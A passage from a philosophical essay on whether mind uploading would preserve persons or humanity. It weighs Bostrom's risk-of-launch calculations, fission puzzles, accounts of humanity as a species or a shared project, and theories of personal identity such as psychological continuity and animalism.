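The minimum chance is always 100 per cent minus Bostrom's maximum risk, as this comparison shows for someone with 40 years left.

| Expected years afterwards | Quality of life compared with now | Highest risk worth taking in Bostrom's model | Lowest chance that the upload is you |
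|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | The same | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 1,400 | Ten times as good | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 60 | The same | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 60 | Ten times as good | 93.3% | 6.7% |

A person who is nearly sure that scanning kills could therefore still have a self-interested reason to be scanned. With five years left to live, Ruth would need only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving the scan, and with sixty years left she would need 4.3 per cent. This matches Bostrom's observation that the old and the ill have less to lose from an early launch.

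These low figures depend on giving distant years full weight. Bostrom also runs his models with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, for people who care less about what happens later. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones and 1,400 are worth about 33, so Ruth would need a chance of about 56 per cent. Without discounting, a moderate aversion to gambling with her lifespan, at a level Bostrom takes from health economics, would raise the figure from 2.9 to about 7 per cent.

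Someone might also think that a life is complete at seventy or so, in which case 1,400 years would be worth little more than 40. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and suspects that it appeals to people because old age so often brings pain and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that old people value staying alive, but little evidence about whether they would welcome a thousandth year as much as an eightieth.

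Ruth could also wait until she is dying, an option the first model leaves out. If she uploads with a week left to live, she risks that week for a chance at 1,400 years, and a one in 70,000 chance of gaining them would be enough. So the person-affecting case for uploading is much stronger at the end of life than in midlife, unless waiting exposes her to sudden death or to a disease that destroys her memories first. That case gives healthy people little reason to join a universal upload next Tuesday.

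A 3 per cent chance that the upload is Ruth differs from a 3 per cent chance of surviving an operation, which surgeons can estimate by counting how many patients live. If Ruth's doubt is about what a person is, the answer will probably be the same for everybody scanned in the same way, so all eight billion people will either live or die. Better engineering will not improve these odds, whereas research might make launching superintelligence safer. If the risk never falls, the only options in Bostrom's timing model with undiscounted years are to launch immediately or never. A population deciding whether to upload would be in much the same position, except that a good philosophical argument might change its estimate of *s*.

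An evaluator who cares only about the lineage, meaning a line of intelligent life that can continue through scanning, can ignore *s*, because conscious uploads would continue that line even if they were not the same people who were scanned.

Uploading reverses the usual relation between private and collective caution. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles with advanced AI than humanity as a whole should, because they gain a longer life if the gamble succeeds, while humanity stands to lose its entire future if it fails. With uploading, humanity's future continues even if the people scanned do not survive, so an evaluator who cares about that future can accept a riskier scanner than the people being scanned should.

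### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand, more generally, for the expected fraction of the population that dies. A commenter on the forum version saw a serious objection in this. Compare two ways of launching superintelligence:

- In the first, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years.
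- In the second, 97 per cent of people certainly die and the other 3 per cent, chosen at random, get 1,400 years.

Each person can expect 42 years in both cases, so the first model gives both cases the same score, slightly above the 40 years expected from doing nothing. But humanity most likely ends in the first case, while in the second some 240 million people survive and can have children and rebuild. The commenter argues that almost everyone would find the second case horrible, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse.

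The model cannot distinguish them because it counts only the expected number of years lived by people who exist now and has no term for the lineage. It would also give the same score to a universal upload with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, though intelligent life would continue whether or not the people survived. It therefore treats alike an event that ends everything, one that spares a remnant, and one that leaves only successors.

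Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy rises for risks up to that point under the stated assumptions, and it leaves out considerations such as how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the numbers matched. Some people also care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would count against the second deal.

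These are fair points about the second deal, but they don't supply the missing term. The commenter noted that launching at high levels of risk is also optimal in the timing models. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by a twentieth each year, for example, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent. Someone who cares about the lineage has a reason to keep waiting that the calculation leaves out.

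A person-affecting view could give weight to the lineage indirectly, through what existing people want. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out these wishes. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. He says concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thinks the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

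That last answer seems too quick. If Ruth wants humanity to outlive her, its extinction would frustrate an existing person's wish, and a person-affecting view that counts wishes has to count that one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a study of how mortality affects economic choices, notes that unless people are purely selfish, they can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but they have no such hedge against everyone's extinction. If Ruth regards the uploads as humanity's children, a deadly scanner would leave that hedge partly in place.

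Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about catastrophic risks, makes a broader attack in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He finds the exclusive focus on people alive today uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. He calls the passage that adopts this standpoint a "deniability clause". He argues that readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, and if anyone complains, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one perspective implies.

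Häggström also doubts that the model captures what living people want. He expects that most would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand, and would wonder about the sanity of anyone who asked. Overriding them on the ground that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, and he complains that Bostrom does not mention consent.

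Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from forum readers. He would not argue that the person-affecting standpoint is correct, but he thinks it may form part of a more plausible and complicated view, so its implications are worth working out. On consent, he replies that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but somebody else can still set out the risks and benefits to inform that decision. This is a reasonable defence of the research but a weaker defence of how it is presented, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only from the standpoint of people who exist now.

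Consent is easier to obtain for uploading than for launching superintelligence, which nobody can do for herself alone. One person can upload while her neighbour declines. Voluntary uploading would respect the people who think that *s* is zero, and it would still lead to a world containing only uploads if those who declined died without having children. Häggström's complaint applies in full only if someone scans people who have refused.

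### When one person has two uploads

Branching makes it hard to say who counts as an existing person. In Thornley's example, surgeons divide a woman's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Thornley uses such cases to argue that person-affecting views either conflict with the idea behind them or lose their main advantages. Running one scan of a person twice raises a similar problem, provided that a single upload would preserve everything that matters in that person's survival.

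Suppose technicians can scan Anna destructively and start two uploads, Lefty and Righty, to use Thornley's names. His numbers represent how well each life, or part of a life, goes.

| Option | Anna before the scan | Lefty | Righty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 80 | Does not exist | Does not exist |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

People who hold person-affecting views usually treat some people as "extra", typically those who exist only if we make a certain choice, and deny that we ever have to create extra people for the sake of their happiness. So they must decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra.

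If both are extra, Anna appears to have 80 without the scan and only 70 with it, so the scan is bad for the only person who counts. That seems wrong. If only Lefty had woken up, the scan would have given Anna a wonderful continuation worth 100. Thornley, following Parfit, asks how a second success could turn this into a failure. Calling only one of the two extra would be arbitrary, because nothing distinguishes them.

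A compromise is to count each upload at half weight. Split C is then worth 10 + 30 + 30, or 70, so Anna should refuse it. Thornley argues against refusing. Split B is better for Anna than no scan, because Lefty's 90 alone would make it better and adding Righty, whose life is also worth living, does her no harm. Split C is better than Split B, because Righty gains far more than Lefty loses. Split C is therefore better for Anna than no scan. Half weights also give the wrong result in cases of suffering. If Lefty would otherwise exist alone at −100, then under half weights it would be an improvement to lower Lefty to −180 and add Righty at −10.

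The remaining answer is that neither upload is extra, so both count in full. This respects Anna's interests, but it leads to the conclusions that people adopted person-affecting views to avoid. Suppose everyone could either have one wonderful life or split into a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If welfare adds up and we must do what is best, everyone should split once the number of copies is large enough. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission. Uploading would make such splitting easy, because a technician could start the extra copies from a single scan.

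He also imagines humans who reproduce by splitting every seventy years. The far-off people who benefit from a long future would then all be continuations of people alive now, so present people could have a duty to make their lives barely worth living in return for less than a one-in-a-million chance of that future. On the impersonal view, people must make similar sacrifices for strangers.

One reply is that these sacrifices are easier to accept because they benefit the people who make them. Thornley finds little comfort in this when the sacrifice is enormous and the chance of success tiny, and admits that he has no further arguments on this point. Another reply is that people now alive are each owed one good continuation, and that further copies add nothing. This fits the ordinary wish to survive better than adding up welfare across continuations does, and it avoids Repugnant Fission. But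 it implies that Anna should not care whether Righty gets 10 or 60, although Righty has exactly the same connection to her as Lefty. The dilemma is therefore most serious for views that add up welfare, and other views have to explain why Anna may neglect one of her continuations.

Thornley also gives a shorter argument, which he has some sympathy for but does not rely on. On person-affecting views, what we ought to do can depend on whether an upload is the same person as somebody who already exists. If that question has no real answer and we can only stipulate one, our duties cannot depend on it, and the views are false. Whether it has a real answer is a question for the theory of personal identity. Anyone who thinks it has none has no use for *s* and would have to ask directly how much an upload's life should matter to the person scanned.

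### Very long lives bring back the distant future

Some people adopt a person-affecting view partly because it seems to let them focus on the near future. Almost anything we do changes who will meet whom and which children they will have, so in a few generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed if we had acted differently. The philosopher Michael Plant has argued from this that the well-being of future beings more or less does not count, and that we should help long-lived creatures who already exist.

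Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, replies with Bostrom's point that people alive now might live into the distant future. They could then use a large share of the energy and time that longtermists usually imagine going to new generations. As uploads, they could run on faster computers and fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Someone who holds the view and gives this even a modest probability should conclude that most of the good she can expect to do for existing people lies in the distant future.

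Branching would increase the stakes further if both uploads from one scan count as continuations of an existing person. The number of people who count could then grow without limit, and the usual arguments for caring about the far future would apply, as long as that growth starts from the minds of existing people. If branching is a kind of death, as some philosophers hold, it would not increase the stakes. Shulman also mentions distant aliens, who exist whatever we do. Humanity's descendants might one day help them, so even on a person-affecting view there would be a reason to keep the lineage going, though only as a means.

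Shulman's argument restores the size of the stakes, but it does not justify waiting as long as the impersonal view would. An impersonal utilitarian would wait millions of years to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting gives an existing person a one-in-forty chance of dying before the launch. When the remaining risk of catastrophe is about 20 per cent, further delay benefits that person only while it lowers the risk by roughly two percentage points a year. Lengthening the life to be gained from 1,400 years to a billion hardly changes this figure, because anyone who dies before the launch gains none of it.

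Anything that kept people from dying in the meantime would ease the conflict between speed and safety. Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposes cryonics, with uploading perhaps fifty years away, as a way to get the benefits without the danger of launching superintelligence early. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics, or better still in longevity medicine, would justify a longer wait, although hardly anyone signs up to be frozen. But if frozen people can be revived only through a destructive scan, cryonics saves them only if their uploads are the same people.

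## The view that human bodies or a shared human history must go on

Many people want humanity to outlive them but would not be content with just any intelligent successor. If they learned that eight billion conscious uploads were about to replace the human race and would do very well, they might still feel that humanity was about to end. Two views of lineage survival could explain that feeling. The first holds that humanity requires human bodies, so uploads could follow it but not continue it. The second holds that humanity is an undertaking with a history, which successors of any physical form could continue as long as they took it over from us. Both are narrower than Bostrom's view, on which the survival of any intelligent life that began on Earth would be enough.

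### A species that ends but leaves successors

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes three kinds of human extinction. *Terminal extinction* occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, and *final extinction* when it disappears and leaves no successors. *Normative extinction* occurs when we have successors but they lack something that they ought to have.

Suppose genetic engineers create a posthuman species over one or two generations, and the last members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. That would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same is true if people build intelligent machines and then dwindle until nobody is left. But if the machines have no experiences, anyone who thinks nothing has value without consciousness will find the outcome no better than final extinction. Torres also considers an AI that kills everyone and then does nothing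 but make paperclips. That extinction would not be final either, because the AI comes after us, but it would be normative.

If everybody uploaded and no biological humans remained, humanity's extinction would be terminal but not final, whether or not Ruth survived her scan. Whether it would also be normative depends on what our successors ought to have. Bostrom requires little more than intelligence. Finneron-Burns also requires a human body, and the philosopher Robert Adams can be read as requiring a shared history too.

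People who say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, imagines one person who wants to preserve our species and another who would happily see a superior one replace it, and calls views of the second kind "pro-extinctionist". The label fits the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources. It fits less well someone who only thinks that losing the species would be no catastrophe if the successors were good enough. Calling either view pro-extinctionist does not show that it is wrong. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) gives a minimal definition of human extinction, on which things of the type "humanity" existed at one time and none exist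 at a later time. Both of the imagined people could accept this definition while disagreeing about what belongs to the type.

### Three worlds with people but no humanity

Finneron-Burns begins with the dictionary definition of "humanity" as all living human beings. She thinks people who worry about extinction mean something more, and describes three worlds in which human beings live on but humanity has ended.

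Finneron-Burns considers a case in which a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. She doubts that anybody who had worked to reduce existential risk would feel better for hearing that a few happy people had survived. She grants that a classical total utilitarian would see more value in a few good lives than in none. Nobody can say exactly how many people it takes to make up humanity, and she treats this as further evidence against the dictionary meaning. That evidence seems weak. She compares humanity to a forest, and "forest" is still a useful word even though nobody can say how many trees make one.

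In another of Finneron-Burns's worlds, a virus has destroyed everyone's ability to reason. She adds that people might also lose their intelligence by depending too heavily on technology. Nobody could make art or scientific discoveries any more, and humans would hardly differ from other animals. Parfit described people who care less about the sum of happiness than about what Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Finneron-Burns points out that such people have no reason to prefer the virus to extinction, because the virus too would end all of these.

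In the remaining world, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived this. One possible explanation is that flourishing is part of what humanity is, in which case humanity has ended. Another is that flourishing is what makes humanity valuable, in which case humanity still exists but we have lost our reason to preserve it.

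She builds flourishing into her definition, but the other explanation seems more natural. If the misery lasted a century and then lifted, her definition would apparently imply that humanity had ended and then begun again, even though the same families had lived through it. It is easier to say that humanity had survived a century of misery.

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. A world of uploads then becomes a fourth case.

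| World | Are there living human bodies? | What is missing? | Has humanity ended, on her definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors | Yes | Cultural and scientific progress, and probably flourishing | Yes |
| The virus | Yes | Reason | Yes |
| Universal misery | Yes | Flourishing | Yes |
| Uploads only | No | Human bodies | Yes |

The survivors, the infected and the miserable all have human bodies, so their cases show that human bodies are not enough for humanity to continue. But these cases give no reason to think that bodies are necessary, so her verdict on uploads needs a separate argument.

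Finneron-Burns makes the opposing case well. Uploads could make discoveries, have emotions and live in a rich culture. They would not catch diseases, so they might far outlive us. They might also have less work and no physical pain, though they would probably still feel emotional pain. If humanity consists of abilities, achievements and relationships, it could continue without a single human being. She adds that people who believe this have their priorities in an odd order, because *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly die out one day. Perhaps they should spend less effort on delaying that extinction and more on having conscious machines or uploads ready before it happens.

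She expects many people to recoil from this and insist that human bodies must do the thinking and make the culture. But she accepts that they then have to explain why bodies matter apart from what people do with them.

### Whether kinship needs a reason behind it

Her explanation relies on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters objectively, from the point of view of the cosmos, and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots compose the music does not matter objectively, but it may matter to us that humans do, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

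Caring in this way is not confused. A father at a school concert can want his own daughter to play the solo without believing that she is the best violinist in the room. If somebody told him that another child would play it just as well, he could agree and still be disappointed.

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, finds this defence of the definition unpersuasive. He thinks kinship should guide a rational choice, such as a choice between policies, only if there is a sufficiently strong reason why it should matter to us. That demand is fair, because people have also felt kinship with their own race or caste, and the strength of the feeling did not justify what they did because of it. The father has more than a feeling, because he has raised his daughter and has duties to her, and sharing a species is a much weaker connection than that.

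Finneron-Burns writes that, on her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. Taken literally, this means that a planet of thriving uploads is no better than an empty one. She may mean only that it is no better in terms of humanity's survival, which is much easier to accept.

An appeal to what matters to us could also end up favouring the uploads. If Ruth's husband talked to her upload every evening, he would probably feel closer to it than to a stranger with a human body. If most people came to feel this way about their uploaded relatives, bodies would no longer matter to them, and the argument for putting bodies in the definition would fail. The answer would then depend on whom we asked and when, because once everybody had uploaded, the only ones left to ask would be uploads, who might well feel kinship with their own kind.

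The missing reason might lie in the things people do with their bodies. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Scheffler's examples of what would disappear with us include beautiful singing, graceful dancing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. A person who loves dancing has a reason to want there to be bodies that can dance. Much of our art is about hunger, sex, illness and growing old, and beings who had never known any of these might get little from it. This is a real reason, but it does not fully support the definition. Uploads would remember having had bodies and could have simulated ones, and many jokes and nearly all of mathematics do not need a body.

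If human bodies are essential to humanity's survival, the interests of humanity and of its members can conflict. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change, where people might have to give up meat, travel and washing machines so that humanity can last longer. Uploading could produce a sharper conflict. If people survive as their uploads and live longer and better lives, each person might gain by uploading, but humanity would end if everyone did so.

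### Humanity as something people are doing together

Attachments between people and the projects they share may give a better reason for humanity to go on than human bodies do. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which will arise from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks there may also be impartial reasons, but expects them eventually to favour hastening the species' end. Handfield is writing about *Homo sapiens*, but an upload could also have attachments and projects.

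Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, bases our concern for the future on projects of this kind. He wanted a better answer to a puzzle of Parfit's. It seems wrong to use up the world's resources, but our choices affect which people are born, so the people of the distant future could not complain that we had made them worse off, provided that their lives were worth living.

Parfit wanted a principle that would rank whole futures, even when entirely different people live in them. Adams doubts that we can rank futures this way. He suggests that we start instead from a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that people generally share. These projects include the hope for a more just and peaceful society and the search for scientific and philosophical understanding, which may never end. They also include artistic and cultural traditions,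 including those we happen to belong to, with all their accidents of history. Another is our interest in our children and grandchildren, and the hope that they too will be able to make their children's lives part of their own projects. Adams thinks we have reason to favour whatever helps these projects along.

Adams does not think that concern for the quality of future lives can replace commitment to the human project, because it leaves out how people came to have those lives. Suppose two civilisations in the year 3000 are equally happy, but one grew out of ours, while the other began from nothing after everyone here had died, and knows nothing about us. Someone committed to the human project would care very much which one came about. Adams compares this with how we think about our own futures, where we care about the shape of a whole life and its connection with the present and the past,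 as well as the single experiences in it.

Adams believes that we owe this project some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect. He does not argue for this at length, but refers readers to another of his papers for relevant considerations. He cites Jonathan Bennett's idea of a "great adventure" as much the same commitment, though Bennett did not regard it as a moral obligation.

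Sauchelli's question applies here too, since someone could ask why an attachment to a project should bind anybody. Adams can answer it better than Finneron-Burns can, because people can say what is good about peace or knowledge without mentioning that it is ours. But conquest and slavery have also been long human projects, and we owe them no loyalty. So a project's purpose must matter, as well as the fact that our ancestors began it.

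As Fanciullo summarises him, Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a wonder of nature, a great work of art or a culture, and that anyone who responds properly to this value will be disposed to ensure that humanity survives. This does not commit him to wanting as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns illustrates the point with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can cherish and want to last without wanting more Sphinxes. She objects that people die, unlike the Sphinx, so humanity can last only if new people keep replacing the old. Her objection would be much weaker in a world of uploads who could live indefinitely.

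Frick's comparisons lead to different conclusions about uploads, however. If the Sphinx crumbled and masons carved a perfect replica, the Sphinx would still be gone. If humanity is valuable in the way that a monument is, a world of copied minds might be only a very good reproduction. But a culture lasts because people hand it on, and a folk song can survive after everyone who first sang it is dead. Humanity seems more like the song, since an upload could have everything that, according to Finneron-Burns, Frick finds special about humanity: our capacity for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history.

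In Frick's case of the generations that know nothing of one another, people have no sense of history. They have human bodies and can reason. They may be happy, and each generation may build some culture of its own, so the case differs from all three of Finneron-Burns's worlds. Finneron-Burns suggests that they lack a connection with the people before and after them, and knowledge of what those people did or will do. Frick says only that much of humanity would be lost, so his view seems to allow humanity to survive in part, unlike a species, which has either died out or not. For example, a generation might keep its science but lose its music, or remember one continent's past but forget another's.

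### What uploads would have to inherit

Uploads would avoid the fate of Frick's generations only if they inherited enough from us, beginning with memory. An upload made from a faithful scan would remember its childhood, its language and the songs it learned at school. If technicians erased these memories before starting the uploads, the result would be eight billion capable minds who knew no more about us than Frick's people know about their parents. A complete library on the same hardware would help only if they wanted to read it and learned how. Sauchelli uses the term "cultural successor" for a being that can appreciate and develop what our culture has produced, though he applies it to biological descendants.

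Uploads would need our institutions as well. Adams remarks that most of us think a nation can be guilty, deserve something, or be compensated for a past wrong, though hardly anyone believes that a nation is something beyond its people and how they are related. A country still owes a debt after everyone who borrowed the money has died. If uploads kept the courts, treaties and universities running, they would take over such debts along with the benefits. If they immediately abolished every institution and designed new ones, they would have our memories but would have dropped much of what earlier generations were trying to keep going.

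The third part of the inheritance is unfinished work. The paper *Unfinished Business* develops Bennett's idea that it would be unfortunate if humanity went extinct soon, because important business would be left undone. Torres gives the example of a complete scientific theory of the universe, and quotes the writer I. F. Clarke, whose 1971 examples included world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law.

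It matters here who finishes the work. If aliens who had never heard of us found the complete theory, somebody would know the truth, but our search would still have failed. An uploaded physicist who woke up with a half-finished calculation in her head would be continuing our search. Once the theory was complete, finding it would no longer be a reason to keep humanity going, but the reasons Adams gives might still hold, since he thinks the pursuit of knowledge could go on without limit.

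Adams counts our hopes for our grandchildren, and for their grandchildren, as part of the human project. This part is harder for uploads to continue, because uploads who never died might see no need to create anyone new. A civilisation with the same eight billion members for a million years would have given up raising new generations, which every earlier society did. Uploads could avoid this by creating new minds and bringing them up, so it is no objection to uploads as such.

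None of these inheritances requires any upload to be a person who lived before. Human projects have always passed to new people. A medieval cathedral, for example, could be finished by people who had not laid its foundations. Parfit's puzzle is about a future that contains nobody now alive, and Adams offers the idea of a shared project as a way to care about that future.

Suppose Ruth is halfway through writing a history of her town when the brain scan used to upload her kills her. Her upload wakes with her notes, her opinions about the town council and her wish to finish the book. Even if the upload is somebody new, it finishes the book, much as a daughter might complete her mother's manuscript, but with the advantage of knowing how Ruth planned to begin the next chapter.

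Unlike a daughter, who knows that her mother wrote the earlier chapters, the upload would believe that she had written them herself. If scanning kills, everyone in a world of uploads would be wrong about who did almost everything before the scan, and nobody would mourn the eight billion dead. The work and the institutions could continue despite this mistake. But people who share a history ought to know what happened in it, and uploads would be better heirs if they knew that the scanner had killed their predecessors and remembered them as predecessors.

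### Successors built by imitation

If a shared history can pass to new people, it might also pass to machines that do not copy anyone's brain. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. If nothing outside the Earth has such value, our extinction could be a loss on a cosmic scale. They therefore believe that if a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, were about to make us extinct, we should build humanoid robots to preserve what they could of that value.

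Some of the robots would succeed particular people. The model for this is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to replace her dying daughter by learning everything about how the girl behaves. Lavazza and Vilaça would load a robot with a large store of someone's memories, as stories, images, sounds and smells, and extract the person's character from the record of their life. They would not scan the brain, so this is closer to the language model trained on a diary than to an emulation, and the robot would presumably have to guess wherever the record had gaps.

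Other robots would not be successors to any particular person. Engineers would base them on average human psychology and give them knowledge of our world and typical human experiences, perhaps drawn from outstanding individuals. Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would still have value because of their continuity with humanity as a whole. Their proposal is the clearest example in this literature of the human lineage surviving without any claim that individuals survive.

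They think the robots would probably not be conscious, and accept that much of the value of human life would therefore be lost. But they think some would remain. The robots could add to knowledge and treat one another well, even without moral feelings. They might also restart life from chemical ingredients, or speed up evolution until sentient beings like us existed again.

The published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, questions how much such a world would be worth. It accepts for the sake of argument that an unconscious machine could be psychologically continuous with one of us, so that a person might survive human extinction as an "AI zombie". Some philosophers also hold that knowledge, achievement and relationships are good for people whether or not they feel anything. But the reply suggests that probably few of us would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, even if we acquired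 encyclopaedic knowledge or became superb pianists. We might finish an ambitious novel, but neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read it.

The sleepwalker comparison is persuasive about what is good for a person. The reply extends the point to the value of a whole world with the example of one full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, all advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. It is hard to see much value in such a world. Adams's projects would be undermined too, since a society can hardly become more rewarding if nobody in it feels anything. One of Lavazza and Vilaça's reasons withstands the objection, however. If unconscious robots could bring sentient life back, they would be worth building for that purpose, just as a seed bank is worth building even though seeds are not conscious.

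According to the reply, the case for conscious successors is much stronger. Humanity's extinction would be "benign", in the reply's term, if the people who made up humanity lived on in that form. Even if nobody lived on, the value of a world of conscious beings with our better qualities would be less open to doubt. Conscious uploads would be such successors, and they would inherit far more of our memories than the robots could.

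They would also inherit our worse qualities, which Lavazza and Vilaça hope to leave behind. Since nobody could build billions of sophisticated robots, somebody would have to decide whom to replicate. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young, exclude criminals, or prefer artists and people who have lived through a great deal. They doubt that voters or parliaments could agree, so they would let a machine-learning system choose the individuals and traits, aiming for a society like ours with as few of its flaws as possible. Such a society might well be kinder than ours. But Adams's human project includes particular traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity", and a system that selected the best of them would discard many that people now love. A universal upload would need no such selection, because it would include everyone, with their flaws and their traditions.

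## Whether an uploaded person is the same person

Philosophers disagree about whether people would survive a universal upload, even if all their memories were preserved. Depending on the theory of personal identity, a world of uploads could contain all of the eight billion people alive today, some of them, or none. How many survive matters little on the impersonal view, or to someone who cares mainly about the human project, since projects pass to new people anyway. It matters greatly on a person-affecting view, because universal uploading might rescue everyone or kill everyone.

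We again assume that the uploads are conscious, so the only question is who they are. According to the main theories, a person's survival depends on psychological continuity, the life of an organism, or a further fact beyond body and mind.

### Psychological continuity

On the most popular theory, Ruth will still exist next year if someone then is psychologically continuous with her. That person's memories, intentions and character must resemble Ruth's and depend on them causally, through a chain of intermediate stages. Ruth at sixty can be the same person she was at six without remembering anything about that year, as long as she remembered it at ten, remembered being ten when she was twenty, and so on. A stranger who happened to think exactly as Ruth does would not be continuous with her, because his thoughts would not come from hers. Her upload's thoughts would come from hers through the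 scan, so on this theory Ruth survives destructive scanning. She also survives gradual replacement.

If technicians run one scan of Ruth twice, both uploads are continuous with her, but two people cannot both be identical to one person. The usual solution, which Parfit adopted, is to require that the continuity does not branch. Ruth then survives if technicians start only one upload, but if they start two, she ceases to exist and two new people mistakenly remember being her.

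In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson finds this repair arbitrary. (Transhumanism is a movement that hopes to free people from ageing and death through technology, and its "central dogma" is that a person could move from a human body to a computer.) Starting the second upload has no effect on the first, so he sees no reason why it should stop the first from being Ruth. The repair also makes a harmless scan fatal. If Ruth walks out of the clinic while an upload of her wakes in the basement, the continuity has branched, and under the repair neither of them is Ruth. For all anyone knows, Martians could be scanning and uploading people now, so any of us might cease to exist in the middle of a sentence without anybody noticing.

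One could say instead that if someone still has the original body, that person is Ruth. On "closest-continuer" theories, Ruth survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, so she is the upload after a destructive scan and the woman in the clinic after a harmless one. But then physical continuity matters only when there is more than one candidate, and whether the upload is Ruth depends on what happened to somebody else. Two uploads from one destructive scan would still be equally close to her.

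Olson also asks how anyone could make a copy of a person without bringing back the person. He imagines a detailed scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to answer questions accumulated over decades, so that Wittgenstein himself is spared the work. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein, to attract foreign visitors. Both would load the same data in the same way, so neither can ensure that it gets what it wants. A psychological theorist could reply that the British society's plan makes no sense, because if only one upload is made from the scan, that upload is Wittgenstein. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nobody can make a mere copy from the scan without making at least two uploads.

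Some transhumanists avoid these problems by claiming that a person is a pattern of information, which can exist in many places, as *Moby-Dick* exists in many copies. On this view, if technicians ran every scan a thousand times, there would still be only eight billion people, each in a thousand computers. In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, and that the leading theories of personal identity rule this out because they treat minds as concrete, particular things. Olson objects that Ruth changes, as when she falls asleep and wakes up, but patterns do not. Chairs can be moved from a square into a circle, but squareness itself never becomes circular. Ruth may be an instance of a pattern, but so is every object, so this gives no reason to think anyone could upload her.

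Without the pattern view, how many of today's people survive in a world of uploads depends on how carefully technicians avoid branching, which means running more than one emulation of the same person at once. Anyone with only one running emulation is still alive. A stored backup does no harm, but starting it alongside the running upload ends that person's existence.

### The organism that stays behind

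Olson thinks that puzzles about copies stem from a deeper problem, which is that people are material things. A material thing can replace all its matter over the years, as living bodies do, but not all at once. Uploading in one step sends only a description of a person, so it cannot send the person, just as nobody can send a dog by telegraphing a complete description of it.

An animal is the most obvious candidate for the kind of material thing we are. When Ruth looks in a mirror, she sees an organism that is exactly her size and does everything she does, and on the animalist view she is that organism. Whether the scanner leaves the organism unharmed, injures it or cuts it to pieces, the organism stays where it was. The computer cannot be that organism, because it was never a microscopic embryo. Some philosophers think we are brains, but Ruth still would not move to the computer, since her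 brain stays behind too.

No organism can be moved to a computer by a transfer of information. If Ruth could be, she would not be an organism even now, before anyone has built a scanner. Believers in uploading therefore need an unusual account of what people are. One such account compares a person to a statue and the organism to the clay. The two occupy the same space, but the statue might outlast the clay if a sculptor replaced the clay bit by bit, and perhaps a computer could replace the organism in a similar way. Olson replies that this is only an assertion that people can survive a complete change of matter, and does not explain how any material thing could.

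Gradual replacement is harder to judge. An animalist could allow that Ruth stays alive with silicon circuits in her skull, much as she would with an artificial hip, while her body lives. But once the body dies and only the circuits are running, the animal is dead. On this view, a world with no biological humans would contain none of the people alive today, whichever method they had chosen. Running a scan twice would only create two new people instead of one.

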